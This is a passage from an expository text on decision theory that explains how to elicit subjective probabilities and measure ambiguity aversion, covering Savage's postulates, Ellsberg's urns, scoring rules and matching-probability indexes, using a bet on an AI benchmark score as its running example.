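Her degree of belief is between 12/32 and 13/32. Each further toss halves the width of the interval, so ten tosses place it between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, or about 0.3994 and 0.4004. For n tosses, let k be the largest number of sequences that she considers, together, no more likely than the event. Her degree of belief is the limit of k/2ⁿ as n grows.

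The observer doesn't need to know what $100 is worth to her. If it is worth 10 units, the ticket on twelve sequences is worth 3.75 units, the ticket on the event 4, and the ticket on thirteen sequences 4.06. If it is worth 100 units, all three numbers are ten times larger and their order is the same. The method also works for the cautious person of the last section, who weights a probability p as p². The weights are 0.141 for twelve sequences, 0.160 for the event and 0.165 for thirteen, so the order is still the same.

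De Finetti assumed that a person can always divide the possibilities into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought P6 was easier to accept. It requires only a coin she can toss enough times that no single sequence is likely enough to affect her preference, even if some sequences are more likely than others. He then proved that equally likely divisions must exist.

The coins can also reveal inconsistent opinions. Savage gave the example of someone who considers all 32 sequences of five tosses equally likely but also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on the first two tosses. Six sequences have four or five heads, and eight begin with two heads, so this person has to change one of the two opinions, but the postulates don't determine which. Savage would have kept the opinion that the sequences are equally likely, because people are surer of it, but he regretted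 that he had no theory of what being surer means.

Savage considered assigning probabilities to probabilities. Suppose our bettor thinks the right probability for the threshold event is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.50. The average is 0.40, so she would bet exactly like someone who gave the event a probability of 0.40. Savage therefore rejected the idea.

Savage also admitted that he could only roughly determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat. Our bettor may be sure that she prefers the AI ticket to eight sequences, and sixteen sequences to the AI ticket, yet at twelve have no preference and not be indifferent either. She then violates P1, and the observer can say only that her degree of belief is between 0.25 and 0.50. In 1954, Savage expected theories of incomplete preference to be a blind alley, but in the second edition he called it tempting to represent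 an unsure person by a set of probabilities. If someone has hardly thought about an AI event, the range probably describes her better than any single number in it.

### What the theorem proves

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, then there is a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences in this way. Her utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

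P1 to P5 produce only a ranking of events, which isn't enough to give them numerical probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some rankings of a finite list of events satisfy the conditions above but match no probabilities. P6 supplies the numbers. P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, which a $100 ticket doesn't have. Savage later learned, to his surprise, that the seven postulates together also put upper and lower limits on utility, so no outcome can be infinitely good or bad. He had already argued that anyone who would risk crossing the street to greet a friend doesn't treat immediate death as infinitely bad.

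Neither the theorem nor coherence shows that a person's probability is a good one. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler think this is a serious weakness when there are no frequencies or symmetries to base a probability on. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) summarizes their argument that any particular probability is then arbitrary to some extent, and that it may be more rational to admit this than to choose a number for the sake of consistency. They have a point about what a person ought to believe, but an observer only wants to find out what she does believe. If she has no definite degree of belief, her failure to satisfy P1 will show it.

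The probabilities are also unique only if we treat $100 as worth the same in every state. For the bettor who would value a dollar twice as much if a model passed the test, Savage's method would give 0.57 instead of 0.40, even if her choices satisfied all seven postulates.

### The shortcut through known chances

Savage derived probabilities from preferences alone. In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann made the task easier by assuming that some chances are already known, such as those of a fair roulette wheel. In their theory, as Formenti describes it, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances instead of a fixed outcome. For example, an act might give a 70% chance of $100 if a model reaches 90% and a 20% chance of $100 if none does. Two states are then enough, because the wheel provides the fine gradations that Savage obtained from P6.

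An observer who has a wheel, or an urn of 100 numbered balls, can look for the matching probability. This is the known chance of a prize that a person finds exactly as good as the same prize paid if the event happens. Let p be her degree of belief in the event and q the matching probability. Then

p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0) = q·u(100) + (1 − q)·u(0),

which simplifies to (p − q)·(u(100) − u(0)) = 0. Since she prefers $100 to nothing, p must equal q, whatever the two utilities are.

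The four people in the last section were all indifferent between $16 and the $100 ticket, although their degrees of belief ranged from 0.16 to 0.63. Each person's matching probability would equal their degree of belief, so the observer wouldn't have to measure how they value money or weigh risk.

Some practical problems also cancel out. Doubt that the observer will pay reduces the value of both tickets by the same proportion, as does a year's wait for the money if the observer pays both kinds of prize on the same date. But the effect does not cancel out if the event changes what the prize is worth. Nor does a preference for known chances over unknown ones, and a bettor with that preference may have a matching probability lower than her degree of belief.

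### Making truthful answers pay

Savage thought that someone checking her own consistency need only ask herself what she would do. An experimenter may want real choices, but one real choice can affect the next. Savage described a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, offering him the other two won't show how he ranks them, because he would now be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three. The experimenter then draws two of them at random and gives him the one he ranked higher.

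Economists now use the same idea to elicit probabilities. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents it as a list of 100 questions. In the first, our bettor chooses between $20 if the event happens and a 1% chance of $20. The known chance rises by one percentage point with each question, up to 100%. She says at which question she would switch from the event to the known chance. The experimenter then draws one question at random and gives her the option she chose on it. She should switch at about 40%, her matching probability.

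If she says 30% instead, then on the questions offering a known chance of 31% to 39%, she gets that chance when she would rather have the ticket on the event. If she says 50%, she gets the ticket on questions just above 40%, where she would prefer the known chance. Neither misreport changes what she gets on the other questions, so she can't gain by misreporting.

The initials BDM stand for Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published the original method in 1964. David Grether applied it to beliefs in 1981, and Edi Karni analyzed that version formally in 2009. Healy thinks the idea comes directly from Savage. In the older presentation, the person names a probability and the experimenter draws a random one. If the drawn probability is higher, the person gets that chance of the prize. Otherwise, she gets the ticket on the event. The two presentations are equivalent in theory,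 but Healy reports an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which answers were more accurate with the list.

The method assumes that the person treats each question separately. Someone who prefers known chances may instead see the whole list as one gamble and use the random draw to hedge against the unknown chance. Healy and Alexander Brown found that people didn't answer truthfully when all the questions were on one screen, but did when each had its own screen and the order was random.

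The penalty for a wrong answer is also very small. If our bettor switches at 30% instead of 40%, her overall chance of winning falls by 0.45 percentage points, which lowers her expected winnings by about 9 cents if the prize is $20.

An AI event is also difficult to bet on because the experimenter must verify the result before paying. Healy knows of no method that strictly rewards truthful answers about events that nobody can observe, and he suspects that none exists. For the threshold event, the experimenter can record the random draw and pay after the deadline. This would not work for an event that has no deadline or whose occurrence people would dispute.

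### Payment in lottery tickets

A scoring rule pays a person according to how close her reported probability is to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, the payment falls with the square of the distance between the two. Someone who dislikes risk will move her report towards 0.50, because at 0.50 she earns the same either way. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that a person with a typical dislike of risk whose degree of belief is 0.30 would report 0.34.

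The remedy is to pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. If she reports q, her chance of the prize is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Our bettor's options include these:

| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance at a belief of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 51% | 91% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 64% | 84% | 76% |
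| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Because she gets either the prize or nothing, all she can do is maximize her chance of the prize, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. If her degree of belief is p, reporting q instead lowers that chance by (p − q)², so she always does best to report p. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a general version, in which the person wins if her prediction error is smaller than a random number.

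Harrison and colleagues tested the idea on 138 people. They filled a cage with 100 red and white balls in a proportion the participants didn't know, spun it in front of them and asked how likely a red ball was. They paid 68 people in money and 70 in chances of winning $50. The reports of those paid in chances were on average 18.7 percentage points from 50, compared with 14.2 for those paid in money, as one would expect if the method removes the effect of risk aversion. The reports of those paid in chances were also closer to the true share of red balls, with an average error of 12.8 points instead of 15.2.

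*Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which 126 people spread their beliefs about the share of red balls over ten ranges. The form of payment made no detectable difference to their answers, as the theory predicted, since ordinary risk aversion hardly distorts answers of that kind.

Other evidence is much less favorable. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a randomly selected urn was red and then asked them to report it, for a prize of $8, so any other answer was a mistake. Students who could see how each report affected their chances of winning made many mistakes, mostly towards 50%. Those who couldn't see this made far fewer, with no bias in either direction. A third group learned the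 figures gradually from feedback, and their error rate rose to match the first group's. In the working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the error rate with full information was over 40%, and only 15% of the participants were consistently truthful.

Confusion about the task can't explain this, since the same task was easy without the figures. A calculator that computed the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but people still made many mistakes. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose directly among the pairs of chances, most still didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

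This bias could greatly exaggerate the probability of an unlikely AI event. Suppose someone believes an event to degree 0.01 and reports 0.11. Her chance of winning the prize if the event happens rises from 2% to 21%, while her chance if it doesn't happen falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The trade looks attractive, but it makes her reported probability eleven times her actual one. For our bettor at 0.40, a pull towards 0.50 would distort the report less.

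An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by hiding the figures. Asking without payment may also work about as well. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared both payment methods with unpaid questions in an online experiment, and *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the theoretical advantages of payment did not always produce better data.

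### Outcomes that cannot occur in every state

Savage defined a preference between two outcomes as a preference between two constant acts. For example, a person prefers $100 to nothing if she would rather have $100 in every state than nothing in every state. This definition works for money, but P3 makes it difficult to apply to many other outcomes.

Savage considered someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. The person would rather have the bathing suit, but not if he learned that there would be no water nearby, which seems to violate P3. Savage replied that the outcome is something like a refreshing swim with friends, rather than owning a bathing suit, and that such a swim is better than sitting on a beach with a new racket wherever the picnic turns out to be. But nobody can have a refreshing swim at a picnic without water, so no act can lead to a swim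 in every state.

A bet on the threshold event has the same problem. If the outcome is "$100", the bettor can receive it in both states, but it may be worth more to her in one of them. If the outcome is "$100 just after an AI model took my job", its value is fixed, but she can't receive it in a state where no model was good enough to take her job. Ramsey needed an Almighty to award such prizes, and Savage's theory requires the bettor to have preferences about acts she knows are impossible.

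### States missing from the list

Savage's theory assumes a complete list of states. In principle, the list would cover everything that could ever matter to a person, and she would make a single decision about how to live the rest of her life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical task and said nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead use what he called small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between states. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that Savage meant his theory to apply only to small worlds. The words Binmore quotes are about planning a whole life, not about the postulates. Savage did think, however, that any realistic use of the theory depends on choosing a suitable small world, though he couldn't give a rule for choosing one.

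The two states in our first table are a very small world. They leave out the possibility that the owner withdraws the test, or that the answers leak into a model's training data. Savage's remedy was to split the states. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet has four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet.

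Our bettor can do the same once she thinks of a leak. Suppose she gives a leak a probability of 0.20 and thinks a model would reach 90% with probability 0.80 after a leak and 0.35 without one. Her probability for the threshold event is then 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.44. A perfectly consistent person would have said 0.44 from the start, but our bettor said 0.40 because the leak hadn't occurred to her.

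The usual rule for learning from evidence doesn't cover this change, because it can't add states to her list. When she learns that an event has happened, she rules out the states in which it didn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

In 2013, Karni and the economist Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing awareness, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a person discovers new states, the old states lose probability to the new ones but keep the same proportions to each other. Suppose our bettor originally gave 0.40 to success and 0.60 to failure, and then realizes that the test's owner might withdraw it. If she gives this new state a probability of 0.10, the other 0.90 is divided in the old ratio of two to three, so success gets 0.36 and failure 0.54. She still has to decide herself how much probability the new state should get.

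The rule seems right for a withdrawal unrelated to how good the models are, but wrong for the leak, which makes success more likely relative to failure and so should change the ratio.

The terms of a bet can protect against some of these discoveries. If both the ticket on the event and the ticket with the known chance are void when the owner withdraws the test, the bettor's matching probability is 0.36/0.90, or 0.40, as it was before she thought of a withdrawal. A clause that voids the bet whenever nobody can run the test as described would cover other causes, including some that neither side has imagined. It wouldn't cover a leak, because the test would still run and a model might still score 90%.

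## Ellsberg's urns and the preference for known chances

The matching method works only for people who treat known and unknown chances alike, but many people prefer known chances. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that this preference can make it impossible to infer any probability from a person's bets.

### The three-color urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

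| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often preferred bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and bet IV on exactly 60, while bet II could win on anywhere from 0 to 60 balls and bet III on anywhere from 30 to 90.

Suppose such a person has degrees of belief r, b and y in red, black and yellow. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the four bets are worth r, b, r + y and b + y. Since she prefers I to II, r must be greater than b. Since she prefers IV to III, b + y must be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Changing the utility of $100 or adding Buchak's function for weighing risk doesn't help, because the larger of two chances of the same prize is still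 better.

The choices also break the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. On red and black, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on the amount and reliability of a person's information about the chances, and on whether that information conflicts. A preference for betting on known chances over unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. It differs from fear of the worst payoff, because all four bets have the same worst payoff, $0, and the same best payoff, $100.

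Ellsberg asked his colleagues these questions informally. Inukai and Takahashi (2009), in *Decision under ambiguity*, gave a version of the questions to 122 university students, with imaginary prizes worth roughly $10, $100 and $1,000. At each prize size, 53% or 54% gave the pair of answers Ellsberg had found common, and 10% to 13% gave the reverse pair, which also violates the sure-thing principle. The students couldn't say that they were indifferent, so some of these answers may be arbitrary, but if all of them were, each of the four possible pairs would get about 25%.

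Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information is scarce or people's expectations differ widely, and he gave the results of research and development as an example. A bet on a future AI model's test score fits that description well.

### Two matches that add up to 0.80

Suppose our bettor finds a $100 ticket on the threshold event exactly as good as a 34% chance of $100, and a $100 ticket against the event exactly as good as a 46% chance. Her matching probabilities, 0.34 and 0.46, add up to 0.80 instead of 1, so they can't both be her degrees of belief.

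Choosing between bets on the AI event and bets on an urn of 100 numbered balls leads to the same contradiction as Ellsberg's urns. She would rather bet on drawing one of 40 named balls than on the AI event, because 0.40 is more than 0.34. She would also rather bet on drawing one of the other 60 than against the AI event, because 0.60 is more than 0.46. If these choices reflected probabilities, she would consider the event both less likely and more likely than drawing one of the 40 balls. The same contradiction arises for any number of named balls from 35 to 53.

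An observer who asked only about the first ticket would have recorded a degree of belief of 0.34, while one who asked only about the second would have subtracted 0.46 from 1 and recorded 0.54. Each number looks like an ordinary probability and gives no hint of the other. A survey that matches only one bet per event can't detect ambiguity aversion, however carefully it pays people.

### Fifty choices each

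Two pairs of choices reveal little about one person, who may have made a mistake or been indifferent. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed an experiment from 2014 in which 154 people made 50 choices each. In every round, a person divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The accounts' prices changed each round. People knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of paying out and that the other two had a combined chance of 2/3, but not how that 2/3 was split. The experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round. A comparison group of 168 people did the same task knowing that all three chances were 1/3.

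A person who dislikes unknown chances can buy equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts and earn the same amount whichever one pays. One participant did this in nearly every round.

For each person and each theory, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink the budgets for the choices to fit the theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and a score of 0.90 means that, by the theory's standards, the person wasted up to 10% of each budget.

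| Theory | Share of the 154 people scoring above 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a chance of 1/3 for each account | 28.6% |
| Extra weight on the worse or the better of the two uncertain accounts | 39.6% |
| A chance of 1/3 for each account, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the last two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| Any rule that treats the two uncertain accounts alike and respects the known chances | 68.2% |

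Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 people's choices fitted any consistent ranking of the options. But neither group fitted expected utility very closely, and the scores of people who didn't know the chances were statistically indistinguishable from those of the comparison group, who did.

The groups differed in how they departed from it. With known chances, rival theories explained little more once the researchers allowed for inconsistent choices. With unknown chances, theories that allow for ambiguity fitted noticeably better. A looser theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who erred at random. The looser theories improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones, which suggests that the real people's departures were systematic.

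The aversion was mild on average but varied widely between people. The second theory in the table fitted 43% of people better than the third did, while the third was the better fit for 45%. An observer therefore can't assume that our bettor is averse to ambiguity, or apply a standard correction for it. The experiment was also simpler than a bet on AI, because people had no reason to think one uncertain account more likely than the other.

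### Asking the bettor to revise

One response is that our bettor has made a mistake and should correct it. Savage reacted this way when his own answers to Allais's pair of choices broke the sure-thing principle. After thinking it over, he changed one of them.

He didn't react this way to the urns. Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their answers in light of the postulates, and found that few wanted to change them. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the postulates, or said they would. The statistician Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty. Savage himself stood by his violations, at least "when last tested by me", Ellsberg wrote.

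Experiments on whether arguments change people's choices in Allais's problem have had mixed results. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen, and violations of the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. A later replication at the University of Osnabrück used real payments and 147 people, of whom 60 violated the principle at first. After reading an argument for it, 32 of them changed their choices to comply. But 33 of the 87 who had complied switched to violating it after reading an argument against it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

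The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck instead asked people in advance which principles they wanted their choices to follow. About 83% picked the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of those then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of these people changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. All three experiments used known chances, so they are only indirect evidence about bets on AI. Still, they cast doubt on the claim that people generally regard such choices as mistakes.

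Another argument for revising uses a coin. If our bettor may choose her side, she can toss a fair coin and bet on the event if it lands heads and against it if it lands tails. She then wins with a probability of exactly 0.50, whether or not the event happens. Yet she values one ticket at 0.34 and the other at 0.46, and in expected utility theory a coin toss between two tickets can't be worth more than the better one. She can answer that the toss gives her a known chance, which neither ticket does. That answer seems reasonable to me only as a description of her taste, because someone who hands her a single ticket hasn't given her that known chance.

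A bettor who is willing to revise her probabilities still has to decide how. She could move to 0.34 and 0.66, to 0.54 and 0.46, or to any pair in between, all of which are coherent. If she settles on 0.44 because the observer wants the probabilities to sum to 1, then 0.44 reflects the adjustment as much as her belief.

### A range of probabilities

Another response is that she has no single degree of belief. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed describing a person's opinion by the interval of odds at which she will bet, and Peter Walley developed a general theory of such intervals in 1991. Our bettor's two matches give her a buying price of 0.34 for a ticket on the event and a selling price of 1 − 0.46, or 0.54.

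Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied a rule for choosing with such a range in 1989. As Formenti describes it, a person evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over a set C of probabilities:

min over p in C of E_p[u].

Economists call this maxmin expected utility, because she picks the option whose minimum expected utility is highest. If C runs from 0.34 to 0.54, the ticket on the event is worth 0.34 to her, and the ticket against it is worth 1 − 0.54, or 0.46. The rule also explains her choices from the urn. The probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3, so bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and she chooses I over II and IV over III.

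A bettor who follows this rule can mislead an observer who pays her in lottery tickets under the quadratic scoring rule. She reports 0.50 because that guarantees her a 75% chance of the prize, while any other report gives her a lower minimum chance over her range. The three methods would therefore give 0.34, 0.54 and 0.50 as the same person's belief.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range of probabilities for an event. The argument uses two bets offered one after the other, with stakes chosen here to suit our bettor's range. On Bet A, she loses $10 if the threshold event happens and wins $11 if it doesn't. On Bet B, she wins $11 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets guarantees her a $1 gain.

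For sums this small, we can treat utility as proportional to money. Bet A has a minimum expected value of −$0.34, at a probability of 0.54, and bet B has a minimum of −$2.86, at 0.34. If she judges each bet separately by its minimum, she rejects both and misses the dollar she would be sure to gain by accepting both. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one of them, because A is favorable below about 0.52 and B above about 0.48.

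Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must make a sequence of choices. Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga didn't establish his conclusion.

Our bettor can collect the dollar by planning ahead. If she has already accepted A, adding B turns an uncertain bet into a certain $1, so she will accept B. Knowing this, she accepts A. She therefore accepts B only if she holds A, although B's terms are the same either way. That would be strange for someone with a single probability, but it makes sense for someone who wants to avoid unknown chances, because B removes the uncertainty in A. Elga's argument therefore seems weaker against a bettor who plans than against one who judges every bet separately.

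In practice, two matches also don't determine the range. If she gives three quarters of the weight to the worst probability and one quarter to the best, her matches of 0.34 and 0.46 fit a range from 0.24 to 0.64, which is twice as wide. Formenti adds that the urn's contents limit the possible probabilities, but in most important decisions a person may doubt that any range she can think of contains the right one.

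### One belief and a dislike of unknown chances

Our bettor may instead have a single degree of belief that her bets don't reveal because she dislikes ambiguity. Each of three simple rules would produce her matches of 0.34 and 0.46, but from a different degree of belief.

| How she arrives at a match | Her degree of belief in the event |
|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.10 from her degree of belief | 0.44 |
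| Multiplies her degree of belief by 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Multiplies her degree of belief by 0.60 and adds 0.10 | 0.40 |

Under the last rule, for example, her belief of 0.60 that the event won't happen becomes 0.36 + 0.10, or 0.46. Two matches can't distinguish these rules, but matches on several related events can help.

Inukai and Takahashi's results give some support to the idea that attitudes matter separately from beliefs. They also asked the students to choose between possible losses from the same urn. A person who follows the maxmin rule should still choose the known chances both times, but only 28% to 33% of the students did, compared with over half for gains. The students had the same information about the balls in both cases, so a fixed range of probabilities with a fixed maxmin rule can't explain the difference. But the losses were imaginary, and people might choose differently with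 their own money.

### Splitting a stake

An observer can look for a range of probabilities by letting the bettor divide her stake between the event and its opposite, as Schmidt (2019) shows in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*. The observer sets a number q, and the bettor puts a share x of her lottery tickets on the event and the rest against it. Her chance of winning a fixed prize is xq if the event happens and (1 − x)(1 − q) if it doesn't. If she chooses x = 1 − q, both chances equal q(1 − q), so her chance of winning doesn't depend on whether the event happens.

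Someone with a single degree of belief p has no reason to split. She bets everything on the event when p is above 1 − q, bets everything against it when p is below 1 − q, and is indifferent when the two are equal. A bettor who follows the maxmin rule splits whenever 1 − q is inside her range. With a range of 0.34 to 0.54, her lowest chances of winning are as follows.

| 1 − q | All on the event | All against it | Split | Her choice |
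|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23.8% | 13.8% | 21.0% | On the event |
| 0.40 | 20.4% | 18.4% | 24.0% | Split |
| 0.50 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 25.0% | Split |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 27.6% | 24.0% | Against it |

The observer learns from these four choices that her range includes 0.40 to 0.50 and lies within 0.30 to 0.60. More values of q would bring the estimates closer to 0.34 and 0.54.

This is exact only for the maxmin rule. Under some other theories of ambiguity aversion, people split over only part of their range, so the observer learns only its minimum width. If people give some weight to the best probability as well as the worst, the observer again can't separate their range from their attitude to ambiguity. People who like ambiguity never split, however wide their range, so they look like people with a single belief. The observer can also miss a narrow range that falls between two values of q.

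Schmidt tried a simplified version on 43 people, with a €10 prize. About 45% split at two or more values of q when betting on an urn with unknown contents. Nearly as many did so when betting on another participant's choice in a game, and many did when betting on the stock market, so ambiguity isn't confined to urns. But about 15% split even when they knew the chances, which suggests that some splitting is error or habit.

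### Hedging between paid questions

The hedging that Healy warned about can hide our bettor's ambiguity aversion. Suppose the observer offers her a choice between a ticket on the threshold event and a 48% chance of the prize, and another between a ticket against the event and the same 48% chance. If she treats the choices separately, she should take the 48% chance both times, since she values the tickets at 0.34 and 0.46.

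But suppose she considers the two choices together, knowing that a fair coin will decide which one counts. If she takes both tickets, exactly one will win, and the coin gives her an even chance of holding it. Her overall chance is then 50% whatever happens in AI, which is better than 48%, so she takes both. The observer concludes that each match is at least 0.48 and that the two add up to at least 0.96, which hides most of her ambiguity aversion.

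This happened in an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li, which Dembo and colleagues cite. Paying for one randomly chosen question roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the questions as a single gamble. Dembo and colleagues think their own data largely avoid this problem, because people saw 50 different budgets one at a time and couldn't plan across them. Mixing bets are more vulnerable to it because they repeat the same event at different odds.

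The observer could prevent hedging by asking each person only one paid question, but would then have only one match from our bettor, either 0.34 or 0.46, and could not tell that anything was wrong. Asking half of a large group about the event and the other half about its opposite would reveal ambiguity aversion in the group's averages, though not in any one person's answer.

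## Recovering a belief from six matched bets

Our bettor matches the threshold event at 0.34 and its opposite at 0.46. Those two answers fit a degree of belief of 0.44, 0.425 or 0.40, depending on how she turns a belief into a match, and four more matches can help settle which. This six-match method comes from Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*. They wanted to study natural events such as movements in share prices, where nobody knows the chances and an experimenter can't work them out from the symmetry of an urn. An observer can first measure a person's attitude to ambiguity without knowing her beliefs, and then calculate those beliefs with one more assumption.

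### Three outcomes and six bets

The observer divides the possibilities into three outcomes. By the date, the highest score of any publicly released model will be at least 90%, at least 70% but below 90%, or below 70%. The observer then finds the bettor's matching probability for each outcome and each pair of outcomes, always using the same prize.

| She wins if the top score is | Her matching probability |
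|---|---|
| at least 90% | 0.34 |
| 70% to 90% | 0.31 |
| below 70% | 0.25 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 |
| at least 90% or below 70% | 0.49 |
| below 90% | 0.46 |

Her mean match is 0.30 for the single outcomes and 0.50 for the pairs. The index of ambiguity aversion is

b = 1 − (mean single + mean pair) = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

The value of b is 0 for someone who treats known and unknown chances alike, positive for someone who prefers known chances, and negative for someone who prefers unknown ones. Our bettor's six matches average 0.40, while a neutral person's would average 0.50, so she gives up a fifth of her chance of winning to avoid ambiguity.

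The second index measures insensitivity, which is how weakly her matches respond when an event becomes more likely:

a = 3 × (1/3 − (mean pair − mean single)) = 3 × (1/3 − 0.20) = 0.40.

The insensitivity index is 0 if a person's matching probabilities respond fully to differences in likelihood. It is 1 if they are no higher for pairs of outcomes than for single outcomes, as might happen if she calls every uncertain event fifty-fifty.

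Most people tend to dislike ambiguity strongly when an event is likely and only a little when it is about as likely as not, and they often prefer the unknown chance when the event is unlikely. The insensitivity index captures this pattern, which a measure of aversion alone would describe poorly.

### Why her beliefs cancel

Suppose a neutral person assigns the three outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Her matches equal her beliefs, so her mean single match is (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3, which is 1/3 because the three probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome belongs to two of the three pairs, so her mean pair match is 2/3. Both indexes are therefore 0, whether she is nearly certain of one outcome or has no idea which will happen.

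The beliefs also cancel for someone who isn't neutral, if each of her matches is a fixed amount t plus a fixed share s of her belief. Her mean single match is then t + s/3 and her mean pair match is t + 2s/3, so a = 1 − s and b = 1 − 2t − s. Suppose a second person also multiplies her belief by 0.60 and adds 0.10, as our bettor does, but her beliefs in the three outcomes are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. She matches the single outcomes at 0.16, 0.28 and 0.46 and the pairs at 0.34, 0.52 and 0.64. Her means are 0.30 and 0.50, the same as our bettor's, although she thinks the threshold event is much less likely.

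The indexes also explain why two matches weren't enough.

| How she arrives at a match | Degree of belief in the threshold event | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.10 from her degree of belief | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Multiplies her degree of belief by 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiplies her degree of belief by 0.60 and adds 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The matches for an event and its opposite give only b, which is the same for all three rules. With the other four matches, we can also calculate a, which is 0.40 for her.

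### From the indexes to a belief

To calculate a belief, the observer has to assume that the bettor's matches lie on a straight line, as they do under each of these rules. If she believes an event to degree p, subtracting her match for its opposite from her match for the event removes the fixed amount t and leaves s(2p − 1). Since s is 1 − a,

p = 1/2 + (match for the event − match for its opposite) / (2(1 − a)).

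For the threshold event, this gives 1/2 + (0.34 − 0.46)/1.20 = 0.40. The other two outcomes have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. The bettor shows the usual pattern of matching likely events below her belief and unlikely ones above it. She matches a score of 70% or more 20 points below her belief of 0.75. She matches a score below 70% at exactly her belief of 0.25, and would match any less likely event above her belief.

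The formula makes the three beliefs add up to 1 for any six matches, so their sum is not a useful check. A better check is to add the match for each event to the match for its opposite. If matches are a straight-line function of belief, the three totals must be equal, and hers are all 0.80.

A curved rule can also pass that check. Beliefs of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28 would fit her six matches if her matches rose more slowly for events of middling likelihood than for likely and unlikely ones. If the observer assumes only that she gives a higher match to whatever she thinks more likely, he can infer that she considers a score of at least 90% the likeliest of the three outcomes, so her degree of belief in it is above 1/3. He can also infer that she considers it less likely than a score below 90%, so her degree of belief is under 1/2. He needs to assume a straight line to narrow this range to 0.40.

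The two indexes require weaker assumptions than the recovered belief does. They are averages of her choices, and they equal 0 for every neutral person, regardless of the shape of anyone else's rule. They can therefore summarize her attitude accurately even when the recovered belief of 0.40 is wrong.

### Betting on share prices against the clock

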